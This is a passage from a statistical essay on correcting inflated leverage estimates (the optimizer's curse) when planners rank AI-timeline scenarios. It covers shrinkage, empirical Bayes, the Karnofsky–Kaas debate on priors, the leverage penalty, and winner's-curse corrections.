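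The ranking also depends on how Levin divided the years into periods. He gave 2029–2032 and 2033–2036 the same multiplier, and together they have 45% of decision importance. Merged into one period, they score 45 × 1 = 45 before shrinkage, the same as the early period's 15 × 3 = 45. Any shrinkage then puts the merged period first. If Levin had instead split the years after 2036 into two periods with 20% each, neither could have ranked first at any weight.

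The shares depend less than the ranking on where the period boundaries fall. With a weight of 0.5, merging the two middle periods leaves the early period's share at 28% and gives the merged period the sum of the two shares it replaces. The boundaries therefore matter little to a planner who divides effort according to the shares, but they can change the decision of one who puts everything into the top period.

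The answer to Levin's question, whether to take the master's degree, is even less sensitive to shrinkage. In the simplified version of his calculation, the job scores 15 × 3^w + 45 and the degree scores 63, so the job wins unless the weight w is below about 0.17, which would require an error variance about five times the true variance. Shrinkage could easily move the early period out of first place without changing the advice.

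This correction assumes that the multipliers are raw impressions. They came from the median answers to a staff survey, and some staff may already have moderated their guesses because they distrusted extreme numbers. If so, applying the full formula would shrink the estimates too much. The median of many answers also tends to have a smaller error than a single answer, which would justify giving it a higher weight, but taking the median doesn't remove a mistake that most of the staff share.

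### When some estimates are less reliable than others

If errors differ between scenarios, each scenario gets its own weight, calculated with its own error variance in place of s². *SAGE* (2026), which describes an automated method for improving AI prompts, uses this version to correct the measured gains of its winning prompts. The raw gains totaled 29.4%. Most of the corrections were substantial because the measurement noise was larger than the true variation. A precisely measured gain keeps nearly all of its value, while a noisy one moves most of the way back to the average.

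In the example below, the prior again has a median of 1 and true leverage typically varies by a factor of 3. Scenario A is familiar and scenario B is not.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated leverage | 4 | 6 |
| Typical error | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 5 |
| Weight | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Corrected median | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Corrected expected leverage | 3.6 | 2.7 |

A has the higher expected leverage even though B has the higher estimate. Unlike in Levin's case, the correction changes the order of the leverage estimates themselves.

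The prior's centre no longer cancels, because B's estimate moves much further toward it than A's does, so it matters whether the planner uses the prior's average or its median. If B were 1.5 times as probable as A, B would rank first on expected leverage, by about 4.0 to 3.6, but A would rank first on median leverage, by 3.4 to 2.7. Leaving out the t²/2 term is harmless when all the weights are equal, but it undervalues poorly understood scenarios when the weights differ.

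For the same reason, an estimate with no information in it shrinks to the prior's average rather than to zero. If a planner knows nothing specific about leverage in 2045, the formula assigns that scenario the average leverage, and the scenario can still rank first if it is probable enough.

Walters warns that the formula can perform poorly if true values are correlated with the size of the errors. Leverage estimates could well have this problem. The estimate for a scenario that few people have studied is likely to have a large error, and the scenario may also have high true leverage because so few people are working on it. A prior shared with the better-known scenarios would then pull its estimate down too far.

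### Learning the prior from the estimates

So far the planner has had to supply m and t. Empirical Bayes methods instead estimate them from the data, by measuring the spread of the estimates and subtracting the part that errors alone would produce. Walters gives a three-step recipe for economists who study large numbers of schools, employers or neighbourhoods.

1. Estimate each unit's value, along with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error).
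2. Take the average of the estimates as the prior's centre. For the prior's variance, take the variance of the estimates and subtract the average squared standard error.
3. Use these in the shrinkage formula for each unit.

A puzzle in the comments under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how this works. There are ten boxes of gold coins, one with an exact label that reads 50. The other nine labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but each is the true number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Should someone take the box marked 60?

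The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 64. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, so the labels vary no more than they would if all nine boxes held the same number of coins. The estimated true variance is slightly negative, so it is treated as zero, which makes the weight zero. All nine estimates then shrink to 48.6, and the box marked 50 is the best choice. Each of the nine boxes actually held 45 coins.

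The method works best with a long list of estimates. Geneticists use it to correct the winner's curse in studies that test variants across the whole genome. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains that the method of Ferguson and colleagues uses the distribution of all the effect sizes to adjust each one. The method is less suited to planners who group scenarios by date, because they have only three or four estimates.

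Even three can be enough for a gain in one sense. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published a proof that shrinking three or more estimates with equal, bell-shaped errors reduces their total squared error on average, whatever the true values are and whatever fixed target the estimates shrink toward. Statisticians at first found this hard to accept. The James–Stein weight is

1 − (J − 2) × s² / (sum of squared distances from the target)

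where J is the number of estimates. But the theorem concerns the total error across all the estimates. It does not promise a better figure for any one scenario, or a better ranking, and the gain can be tiny.

Levin's three distinct multipliers are too few to estimate the right weight reliably. If errors are a factor of 2.2, Walters's recipe, which he intends for large numbers of units, gives a weight of 0.23. Dividing by J − 1 instead of J when calculating the variance, the usual small-sample adjustment, raises it to 0.48. The James–Stein formula, with a target of 1, gives 0.74. The years after 2036 rank first at a weight of 0.23, but the years before 2029 rank first at the other two weights. If errors are a factor of 3.2, the same three methods give weights of 0, 0 and 0.44.

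These differences are unsurprising, because three values are too few to estimate a spread well. Levin's multipliers have a standard deviation of a factor of 3. If they were three random draws from a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, a 95% confidence interval for that curve's standard deviation would run from a factor of 1.8 to about 1,000.

The estimate of the true variance is also often zero. If true leverage and the errors vary equally, the subtraction in step 2 gives zero or less about 39% of the time with three scenarios, even after the small-sample adjustment, and about 12% of the time with ten. A planner who trusted that result would give the leverage estimates no weight, when the right weight is 1/2. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) describes the same problem when statisticians combine a handful of studies. In simulations in *Intuitive joint priors for variance parameters*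 (2019), the variance between groups was hard to estimate with five groups.

Planners also lack the standard errors that step 1 requires. An economist can calculate the precision of a school's estimate from the number of pupils and how much their scores vary. A guess about leverage isn't based on a sample, so the planner has to guess s as well. The factor of 2.2 above was also inferred from indirect evidence.

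Hierarchical Bayesian methods address some of this by treating m and t as uncertain too. The planner gives each a prior, updates those priors on the estimates, and averages over the values that remain plausible, so one unlucky draw cannot reduce the weight to zero. Gelman's group used this approach, as did Smith and Winkler, whose version shrinks estimates toward a blend of their average and a centre the analyst chose beforehand.

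With only three or four scenarios, though, the estimates barely change the prior for t, so the result mostly reflects the planner's assumptions about t. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, suggests a family of priors for cases with few groups. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) advises researchers with few groups to use outside information about how much groups differ. For planners, that means finding evidence of how much leverage varies across scenarios that doesn't come from the estimates they want to correct.

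## Choosing how far to shrink, and toward what

Planners with only three or four scenarios have to choose the centre and width of the prior largely by judgement. People have disagreed about how to do this since 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. He argued that a very high but shaky estimate of how much good a donation will do is probably a fluke. Critics replied that his conclusion came from his choice of prior.

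### Karnofsky's argument

In one example, Karnofsky compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would choose the older one. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, dealt with the same problem by in effect giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. Three five-star reviews then produce a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

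This is shrinkage, with the weight on a beer's real reviews equal to their number divided by that number plus ten. Karnofsky noted that the site gave no reason for choosing ten. He believed that it had once used a larger number, and that lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones when the site lowered it.

For donations, he measured value in standard deviations of the prior, with the average donation at 0. He assumed that a rough estimate could easily be completely wrong, so an estimate of X has an error with a standard deviation of X. The shrinkage weight is then 1/(1 + X²), and the corrected value, which Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic) helped to work out, is

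X / (X² + 1)

An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 2 to 0.4 and an estimate of 10 to about 0.1. Above 1, a higher initial estimate gives the charity a lower adjusted estimate.

Karnofsky's follow-up for GiveWell, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, considers several independent estimates that are equally rough and agree with each other. With K estimates, the corrected value is KX / (K + X²), which peaks at √K / 2. The highest corrected value a charity can reach is therefore twice as high with four estimates as with one. Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, donors should look for independent evidence instead of calculating more precisely.

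The corrected value falls only because the error grows as fast as the estimate. Toby Ord doubted this in the comments and suggested that the error might be half of X, or the square root of X. If the error is half of X, the peak moves to a corrected value of 1, at an estimate of 2. If it is the square root of X, the corrected value is X / (1 + X), which never falls as X grows. Karnofsky replied that, for back-of-the-envelope estimates, the chance that the right answer is zero should stay about the same however high the estimate is. If he calculated that bed nets save a life for $0.0001, he would assume he had made a mistake.

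### The 2013 reply

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013) defends donations aimed at preventing human extinction and similar disasters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that depends on such donations, paid for the work. Kaas starts with an example that supports Karnofsky. A donor considering a charity that invents "metawidgets" thinks there are three possibilities.

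| True value of the donation | Probability | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (metawidgets don't exist) | 49.99% | 0 |
| 1 (they have some modest use) | 50% | 0.5 |
| 100 (they cure lung cancer, say) | 0.01% | 0.01 |

The donor then commissions an analysis that gives the correct answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random. Suppose it gives 100. That result has a 2/3 chance if the true value is 100 and a 1/6 chance otherwise, so it is four times as likely in the first case. The modest possibility contributed 50 times as much as the extreme one before the analysis, and still contributes 12.5 times as much afterwards.

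The result of 100 raises the donation's expected value only from 0.51 to 0.54. A result of 1 would have raised it to 0.80, so the donor should be more pleased with 1 than with 100. But this depends on the prior. If the prior probability of the extreme possibility had been 1% instead of 0.01%, a result of 100 would have raised the expected value to about 4.4.

### Counting the same doubts twice

Kaas's first objection is that an estimate may already include a prior. Karnofsky's formula treats the estimate as a raw measurement, but someone who thinks carefully about a charity will usually have marked down anything that seemed too good to be true. Adjusting the estimate again for the same reason would shrink it too much.

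Karnofsky replied that he had never recommended counting doubts twice. He thought some doubts, such as the knowledge that only 10% of a certain kind of study can be replicated, belong inside the calculation, while others belong in a general suspicion of surprising results. GiveWell still relies mainly on adjustments inside the calculation. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* says that sceptical adjustments to key inputs already deal with most of the optimizer's curse, but admits that GiveWell's staff have not made them consistently.

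Double-counting could matter a lot for leverage. If the staff whose answers Levin adapted had already made the full correction, applying a further shrinkage weight of 0.5 would wrongly cut the share of the years before 2029 from 44% to 28%. Planners can reduce this risk by asking people what they mean by their numbers. "The arguments I've read suggest a factor of nine" is a raw estimate, whereas "all things considered, I'd act on a factor of three" probably isn't. Kaas mentions related advice to share the strength of one's evidence and not one's final beliefs, but accepts that this is often impractical.

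### Priors that nearly rule out large values

Kaas thought double-counting was a smaller problem than the priors themselves. In one of Karnofsky's examples, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate of a charity's value is 10. Under that prior, a true value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a true value of 0, and no realistic amount of evidence about the charity could overcome that.

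Carl Shulman, who has written widely on existential risk, argued in GiveWell's comments that such priors conflict with history. Vaccinations in poor countries seem to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones. Under a bell curve, a charity has only a one-in-tens-of-thousands chance of being four standard deviations above the mean, and a one-in-hundreds-of-billions chance of being seven above. Someone who held that prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that the campaign against smallpox did far more good than an ordinary charity.

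Karnofsky agreed that a bell curve is unrealistic for lives saved but thought a lognormal prior was defensible. Kaas replied that the logarithmic scale weakens the argument, because expected value then includes the extra term for remaining uncertainty. Karnofsky said he had tried it and the results hardly changed.

The table shows a test of this for leverage. True leverage has a median of 1 and typically varies by a factor of 3. In the second column, estimates are always off by a factor of 3. In the third, the typical error factor equals the estimate, so an estimate of 10 is typically off by a factor of 10.

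| Estimated leverage | Expected leverage, constant errors | Expected leverage, growing errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 14 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 2.1 |

Karnofsky is right that expected leverage still falls if errors grow this quickly. But it falls very slowly, and for an estimate of 1,000 it never drops below the prior average of 1.8, which is what we would expect with no estimate. By contrast, under his original formula, an extreme estimate shrinks almost all the way back to the value of an average donation.

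Kaas also asked what could justify an extreme prior. Karnofsky had appealed to people's experience of how much their own actions achieve. But that experience comes mostly from small events whose effects people could see, and it includes no effects that lasted longer than a lifetime. Similarly, seeing a million white swans in the northern hemisphere suggests that a swan in the southern hemisphere will probably be white, but it doesn't reduce the chance of a black one to one in a million.

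Ordinary evidence can overcome even a low prior. Kaas imagines a power law under which only one charity in a million is as effective as people claim work on existential risk to be. Most of the million are obviously doing something else, such as running an animal sanctuary, so a donor can dismiss them without much study. Similarly, the odds against meeting a particular friend in a foreign country may be billions to one, but people easily recognise their friends there.

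### What Karnofsky said he meant

In his reply to Kaas, Karnofsky said he did not think priors "ruled out" very high values. He agreed with the title of Kaas's post, and said his argument succeeds only against a charity that relies on the size of the stakes without offering a strong case for its impact. He added that a person can assign something a very low probability and still be persuaded by evidence. If someone draws a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, each possible result has a tiny probability, but an observer needs only one look at the result to believe it.

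He also said that his prior was about how good an action is relative to others. Helping one person can indirectly affect many others, and might slightly influence humanity's survival. If so, an ordinary charity and one that works to prevent extinction might differ in value by much less than their raw estimates do.

Both sides therefore accepted that high estimates need some correction and that good evidence can overcome a sceptical prior, but they disagreed about how much evidence is enough. This disagreement is much smaller for comparisons between AI scenarios, because nobody claims that one scenario has 10²² times the leverage of another. If true leverage typically varies by a factor of 3, about one scenario in 44 has a leverage of 9 or more. A planner with that prior needs only fairly ordinary evidence to accept a ninefold advantage.

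Kaas cites the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that an estimate should almost never land as far outside the prior as it does in Karnofsky's example. When one does, the prior or the assumed error is probably wrong. If true leverage and errors both vary by a factor of 3, estimates should typically vary by a factor of 4.7, and an estimate of 100 or more should turn up about once in 650 scenarios. A planner who gets such an estimate among only four scenarios should reconsider the assumptions before applying the formula.

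### Fat-tailed priors

If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, a planner shrinks every estimate's distance from the centre by the same proportion on the logarithmic scale. With a fat-tailed prior, the proportion varies. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017), a paper on experiments that compare two versions of a product, explains that when extreme true values are much more common than extreme errors, an extreme result most likely comes from an extreme true value, so it needs little correction.

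In the next table, the first prior is the same bell curve as before. The second is a Laplace distribution on the logarithmic scale, with the same median and standard deviation but a sharper peak and fatter tails. Its upper tail is a power law on the ordinary scale. Errors are a factor of 3 throughout.

| Estimated leverage | Expected leverage, bell-curve prior | Expected leverage, fat-tailed prior |
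|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 27 | 7.0 | 11 |
| 81 | 12 | 31 |

The two priors give nearly the same expected leverage for estimates up to about 9. Above that they diverge quickly, and at an estimate of 81 the fat-tailed prior gives more than twice as much as the other.

A short calculation explains the pattern. Suppose the probability that leverage exceeds some high value L falls in proportion to 1/L^α. On the natural-log scale the prior density then falls as e^(−αℓ), where ℓ is log leverage. Multiplying this by a bell curve for the errors, with variance s², gives another bell curve of the same width whose centre is lower by αs². Adding s²/2 to convert from the median to the mean gives

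expected leverage ≈ estimate ÷ e^((α − ½)s²)

So a very high estimate is divided by a fixed number rather than reduced to, say, its square root. That number depends heavily on the size of the errors. With α = 1.5, the value in Kaas's example, it is 1.6 for errors of a factor of 2, 3.3 for a factor of 3 and about 200 for a factor of 10. The simulation by titotal drew true risks from a power law but still produced enormous overestimates, because its errors were even larger.

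The thickness of the tail can change what planners should do as well as what they should believe. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) show that a company with a limited number of users should run a few large experiments if the tails are not too fat, but try many ideas in small experiments if they are very fat. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) describes the extreme cases, in which the company should split its users equally across every test if the tails are sufficiently heavy, and put them all into one test if the tails are light and users are few.

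People sometimes conclude from results like these that the optimizer's curse is unimportant when a few options are far better than the rest. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* argues that heavy shrinkage makes sense only when true quality varies about as much as the noise, which almost never happens with fat tails. If the best option is ten standard deviations above average, ordinary noise will not hide it.

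That argument works for experiments with thousands of users, where averaging keeps extreme errors rare. Extreme errors are more likely in guesses about leverage, because the errors multiply and people misplace decimal points, as Sempere apparently did. If gross mistakes are more common than truly extreme leverage, an extreme estimate is most likely a mistake. The metawidget analysis is an example, since half the time its result is unrelated to the truth. How far to shrink an extreme estimate depends on whether the prior or the errors have the fatter tail, and planners have little evidence about either.

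A fat-tailed prior would not raise the early period's share under Levin's multipliers. If his multiplier of 1 is the median of the prior, the years before 2029 get a share of 26% under the fat-tailed prior in the table, compared with 28% under the bell curve, and the years after 2036 narrowly get the largest share. Fat tails reduce the correction to estimates of 30 or 100, but slightly increase it for a multiplier of 3.

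### When poorly understood scenarios have more leverage

The standard formula also assumes that a scenario's true leverage is unrelated to how accurately people can estimate it. Walters warned about this assumption, and the economist Jiafeng Chen has studied what happens when it fails. His main example is economic mobility in small American neighbourhoods, meaning how well children from poor families there do as adults. Neighbourhoods with few poor families have noisier estimates, because the data include fewer children, and they also tend to have higher mobility. Shrinking every estimate toward one national average therefore pulls theirs down too far. Chen instead lets the centre and width of the prior vary with the size of the error, which better identifies high-mobility places.

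Neglected AI scenarios may follow the same pattern. In the earlier comparison, using the same prior for both scenarios gave an expected leverage of 3.6 for the familiar scenario A and 2.7 for the unfamiliar scenario B. If unfamiliar scenarios typically have three times the leverage of familiar ones, B's expected leverage rises to 5.6. B overtakes A once unfamiliar scenarios typically have about 1.6 times the leverage of familiar ones.

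Chen could measure the relationship because he had thousands of neighbourhoods, but a planner with four scenarios cannot. Neglected scenarios could also offer less leverage, since people may neglect a scenario because they correctly see little to do in it. Without a specific reason to expect higher leverage in neglected scenarios, a common centre is probably the better default. But a planner who already believes that neglected scenarios offer more leverage should put that belief into the prior, so that shrinking the estimates doesn't erase it.

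### The leverage penalty

A more radical proposal is to give claims of great influence a low prior because of how much influence they claim. It came from a puzzle Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for five dollars and promises in return to use magic powers to save an astronomical number of lives. The promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to make the expected value of paying enormous.

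The economist Robin Hanson suggested a response to Pascal's mugging that Yudkowsky's 2013 essay *Pascal's Muggle* calls a leverage penalty. Most people cannot decide the fate of a vast number of others, because those affected would far outnumber those deciding. The prior probability of being able to determine what happens to N people should therefore fall in proportion to 1/N. A stranger who claims that you can decide the fate of N people then gains nothing by naming a larger N, since the probability falls as fast as the stakes rise.

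Yudkowsky worked through the consequences in a comment on Kaas's post. Before any evidence, every claim of influence has about the same expected value. If the evidence then favours a claim by a million to one, the claim is worth treating as a chance to affect about a million lives, whatever number the stranger named. To believe in a chance to affect 10⁵⁰ future lives, someone would need 166 bits of evidence, or 166 successive observations that each double the odds. He thought someone could, in principle, get that much evidence.

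Others in the thread thought 166 independent bits was a remarkable amount of evidence to expect from a novel argument. Yudkowsky answered that people must treat the prior and the evidence alike. If someone accepts a prior of 10⁻⁵⁰ at face value but, because people are often overconfident, never counts any evidence as stronger than a million to one, then nothing could convince them to pay, even seeing the stranger split open the sky.

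Another objection is that the penalty favours strange conclusions. Evidence that a person has unusual influence is also consistent with their living in a simulation of a critical period in history, where their choices affect very little. Yudkowsky thought that as such evidence accumulated, the penalty would eventually make this the leading explanation, and he doubted that Karnofsky would welcome that result. Kaas adds that nobody is certain the reasoning behind the penalty is sound. If there is even a 1% chance that it is mistaken, a penalty of one in ten billion effectively weakens to nearer one in a hundred, and the original puzzle returns.

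This penalty mostly does not affect the choice between AI scenarios, because it lowers the leverage of each by a similar factor. Anyone who works on AI risk already believes that people alive now may influence a very large future, and that belief has about the same low prior probability whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2045. The penalty does matter when comparing AI with a cause whose benefits are limited to people alive today.

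A planner could still apply the idea to differences between scenarios by assuming that tenfold higher leverage is ten times rarer, which is a power law with α = 1. By the formula above, a high estimate should then be divided by only 1.8 if it is reasonably careful, with errors of a factor of 3, but by about 40,000 if it is a wild guess, with errors of a factor of 100.

Karnofsky also used this value of α to separate acceptable priors from unacceptable ones. If the tail falls more slowly than 1/L, average leverage under the prior is infinite, and the most extreme possibilities dominate every decision. Karnofsky believed his broad conclusions would hold for any reasonable prior whose tail falls faster than 1/L, but he said he had not proved it.

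### Which reference class

A reference class is the group of cases used to set a prior. Karnofsky asked whether the prior for a charity that treats people for parasitic worms should come from other deworming charities, all health charities, all charities, or everything people do to help others, but he had no data for any of these groups.

The width of the class can matter as much as its average. David Barry, a commenter on GiveWell's first post, took a published estimate of $100 per life saved and supposed that it came from the best 5% of charities. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, but for about $260 if they span only one. Barry suspected that this difference explained much of GiveWell's disagreement with Giving What We Can, which also recommended charities.

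For AI scenarios, the choice of class has a similar effect. Suppose errors in leverage are a factor of 2.2, the lower end of the range estimated earlier. A planner who borrowed Barry's wider spread for charities would assume that true leverage varies by a factor of 10, and keep 90% of each estimate's distance from the centre. That prior is almost certainly too wide, because charities differ from each other much more than scenarios that are just different dates for the same technology. If true leverage varied by a factor of only 1.5, the planner would keep 21%. In Levin's example, the years before 2029 would have a 40% share with the first prior and a 20% share with the second.

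Past technologies are no better a source, because nobody has measured leverage for them either. Historians could ask whether early or late work did more to make nuclear power or aviation safe, but a planner would still have to guess at the leverage with the same kind of reasoning that produced the AI estimates.

A planner could also base the prior on a mechanism. For example, if leverage is inversely proportional to the effective altruism movement's resources, Forethought's growth figures imply that it is 2.1 to 6 times higher in 2027 than in 2035. This suggests that estimates for early and late scenarios should shrink toward different centres, since the planner expected a difference before seeing any estimate. But the estimators probably considered growing resources too, so the prior would count the same argument twice. A prior is most useful when it is based on something the estimators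 didn't consider, which is hard to find for AI scenarios.

### Whether anyone can carry out the remedy

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a 2019 essay by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that planners should stop looking for the right prior. It calls the Bayesian correction a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for an attempt to solve a hard problem with a tidy method that needs something people don't have. The correction works for an organisation with plenty of past estimates and measured results, but researchers have not rigorously measured most charitable programmes, and many of the causes that interest effective altruists are new.

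The essay also argues that a person's sense of what is plausible may not amount to a probability. Asked for the chance that an all-powerful god exists, three atheists might answer 10%, 1% and 0.001%, and none could explain why their number wasn't half as large. The analyst describes putting the chance of whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) at 1 in 10,000, then at 1 in 100, and then settling on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. When someone compares many options using numbers like these, some will look good only because of ignorance or error.

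In his version of the remedy, Karnofsky held that explicit Bayesian calculations are rarely reasonable and that people should rely on an intuitive prior instead. The essay's separate objection is that anyone who really has a prior can draw it, and anyone who can draw it can do the calculation. If Karnofsky can't, then he is recommending ordinary critical thinking, and calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

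The best reply came from a commenter in the forum debate on *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, who pointed out that the curse affects every method of picking a winner. A donor who chooses by intuition, or by counting how many different models favour each option, will also tend to pick options that looked good partly by luck. The curse is therefore no reason to prefer those methods to explicit estimates. The commenter added that people can always specify a prior, that disagreement about its details doesn't stop the correction from working, and that critics who complain about bad priors have not explained what a good one would be.

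Another participant answered with an example about coins. Someone wants to pick the coin most likely to land heads from a set of nine. Eight are fair, but the chooser doesn't know that and thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chooser does know that the ninth lands heads 70% of the time (a figure picked here for illustration). The chooser flips each unknown coin twice and applies Bayes' rule, which gives any coin that landed heads both times a 75% chance of heads on the next flip. At least one of the eight will land heads twice about 90% of the time, so the chooser picks the ninth coin, which is the best, only about 10% of the time. Picking at random would find it 11% of the time.

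The first commenter correctly replied that this shows only that a wrong prior gives wrong answers, which is true of any method. The example is still a fair warning. The chooser's prior was far too wide, so the correction was too weak to stop the poorly understood option with the luckiest estimate from winning. A planner who adopts a very wide prior to seem open-minded makes the same mistake.

The essay's objection isn't decisive, because the correction doesn't need an accurate prior. Using the raw estimates to avoid choosing a prior amounts to giving them a weight of 1, which is right only if true leverage varies enormously more than the errors do. As given earlier, a compromise with weight k has an average squared error of k²s² + (1 − k)²t². With k = 1/2, this is smaller than the error from using the raw estimates whenever t² is less than 3s², and smaller than the error from ignoring them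 whenever t² is more than s²/3.

So a planner who keeps half of each estimate's distance from the centre does better than one who keeps all of it or none of it, across a ninefold range of true variances. If errors are a factor of 2.2, this holds for any true spread between a factor of 1.6 and a factor of 3.9. If errors are a factor of 3.2, the range is about 1.9 to 7.3. Many planners who don't know exactly how much leverage varies between scenarios could still say with some confidence that it varies by more than a factor of 2 and less than a factor of 4.

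The result assumes that the centre is roughly right and that the estimates haven't already been corrected. It is also only about accuracy, and accurate estimates can still leave the ranking unclear. In Levin's example, a weight of one half leaves three periods nearly tied, so a small change in the prior would put a different one first.

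## Other safeguards: fresh estimates, divided effort and further research

Planners who can't agree on a prior can still guard against an inflated leverage estimate. They can estimate the leading scenario's leverage again, average several people's guesses, divide their effort between scenarios, or do more research before committing. Each works only under certain conditions, which guesses about leverage don't always meet.

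### Estimating the leading scenario again

Selection does not inflate a new estimate whose errors are unrelated to those in the first, because the planner did not use it to choose the scenario. Suppose again that five scenarios have equal leverage and that errors are a factor of 3.2. The highest estimate is typically 3.8 times too high, but a new estimate of the same scenario is as likely to be too low as too high.

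A second estimate helps only if it is really new. Suppose the errors in the two estimates follow bell curves of the same width on the logarithmic scale and have a correlation of r. The second error then averages r times the first. If the first estimate is typically 3.8 times too high, the second is typically 3.8^r times too high, which is about 2 for a correlation of 0.5 and 2.9 for 0.8. If a planner just rereads the arguments that made 2027 look important, the correlation will be close to 1, and the two estimates will agree, which can look like confirmation. Asking other people helps only if they use different evidence or reason differently.

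The planner should re-estimate the close rivals too. In the same example, the runner-up's estimate is typically about 1.8 times too high. If the planner re-estimates only the leader, the leader's figure will tend to fall to its true level while the runner-up's stays inflated, so the runner-up may wrongly overtake it. Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inference for Losers* that ranking by estimates has the opposite effect on low-ranked scenarios, biasing their figures downward.

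Statisticians often choose an option with one part of their data and estimate its value with the rest. This removes the bias but makes the choice worse. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, measured this loss in simulations based on JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. Choosing a site with only half the data reduced the average true earnings gain at the chosen site by $514, or more than a quarter.

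Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on what the planner needs. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, ordinary estimates from all the data were best for picking an option. When the options were similar, cross-fitting, which rotates the parts of the data used for choosing and for estimating, gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value. A planner could likewise ask half the advisers to rank the scenarios and the other half to value the winner. That would be more useful for comparing AI with another cause, where the size of the estimate matters, than for choosing between AI scenarios.

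A disappointing second estimate doesn't prove that the first was inflated. At JOBSTART's San Jose site, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group over two years. When the US government tried to copy the programme at 12 other sites, participants earned $1,135 less than the controls. Andrews and colleagues found that correcting for selection changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3, because that site was so far ahead of the others. They concluded that the winner's curse alone could not explain the failure, so the programme's effect probably differed between places. A second leverage estimate can also differ for a real reason, for example if the first was made for a researcher's career and the second for a funder.

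### A statistical correction without a prior

The correction that Andrews and colleagues applied to JOBSTART needs no prior. It uses the fact that the winner's estimate must be higher than the runner-up's, since otherwise it would not have won. If the errors follow a bell curve, the winner's possible estimates form a bell curve cut off at the runner-up's estimate. The corrected value is the true value that would put the observed estimate exactly in the middle of this cut-off curve. If x is the winner's estimate, y the runner-up's and μ the corrected value, then

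P(error > x − μ) = ½ × P(error > y − μ)

The cut-off has little effect when the winner is far ahead, and μ is then close to x, but the correction can be very large when the two estimates are close.

In Levin's example, the years before 2029 have a product of 45 and the runner-up has 25. If the multipliers have independent errors of equal size on the logarithmic scale, the method reduces the early period's multiplier from 3 to 1.9 when the errors are a factor of 2.2, and to 0.9 when they are a factor of 3.2. Both error sizes are plausible, so the method removes the need for a prior, but its answer depends heavily on another guess, the size of the errors.

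The original JOBSTART report gave no standard errors for individual sites, so Andrews and colleagues worked them out from other results. They found that their conclusion about the replication would change only if the standard errors were at least 1.72 times larger. A planner has no such results from which to estimate errors. The method also requires the correlations between errors, and it estimates only how good the chosen scenario is, not whether another would have been better.

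The corrected figures can be very imprecise. Andrews and colleagues also studied neighbourhoods picked for high economic mobility. The uncorrected estimates implied that children from poor families who grew up there would rank 12.25 percentile points higher in adult income than those who grew up in the comparison neighbourhoods. The method above reduced this to 8.19 points, but its confidence intervals were 21.46 points wide on average, compared with 1.13 points before correction. A hybrid method, which they recommend for most purposes, gave 10.27 points with intervals 3.58 points wide.

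Statisticians are still improving these methods. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add some randomness to the selection step. They report shorter intervals than existing methods give, with almost no loss in the quality of the choice. Their method also needs data, so it doesn't help when the estimate is a guess.

### Averaging several people's estimates

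In the comments on titotal's simulation of ranked threats, dan.pandori pointed out that combining many people's estimates reduces noise, provided their errors are partly unrelated. Suppose K people estimate the same scenario, each with an error variance of s² on the logarithmic scale, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. Then

variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r) / K)

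If r is zero, the standard deviation is divided by the square root of K, so it halves with four people. If r is above zero, the variance never falls below r × s², however many people contribute.

Suppose individual errors are a factor of 3.2. Averaging four independent estimates on the logarithmic scale reduces the error to a factor of 1.8, and the typical inflation of the top estimate among five equal scenarios falls from a factor of 3.8 to about 2. If the correlation r between people's errors is 0.5, averaging four estimates reduces the error only to a factor of 2.5 and the inflation to a factor of 2.9. At that correlation, no number of people could reduce the error below a factor of 2.3, which two independent people would achieve.

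Averaging can't remove mistakes from a ranking if most of the estimators make them about the differences between scenarios, such as misjudging how China will behave if AI arrives late. Groups may also come to share more mistakes over time. titotal suggests that people sceptical of a threat may leave an organisation out of annoyance, while those who believe in it recruit others. Discussion can correct misunderstandings but also spread errors, so planners should collect estimates before the estimators talk to each other.

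### Dividing effort between scenarios

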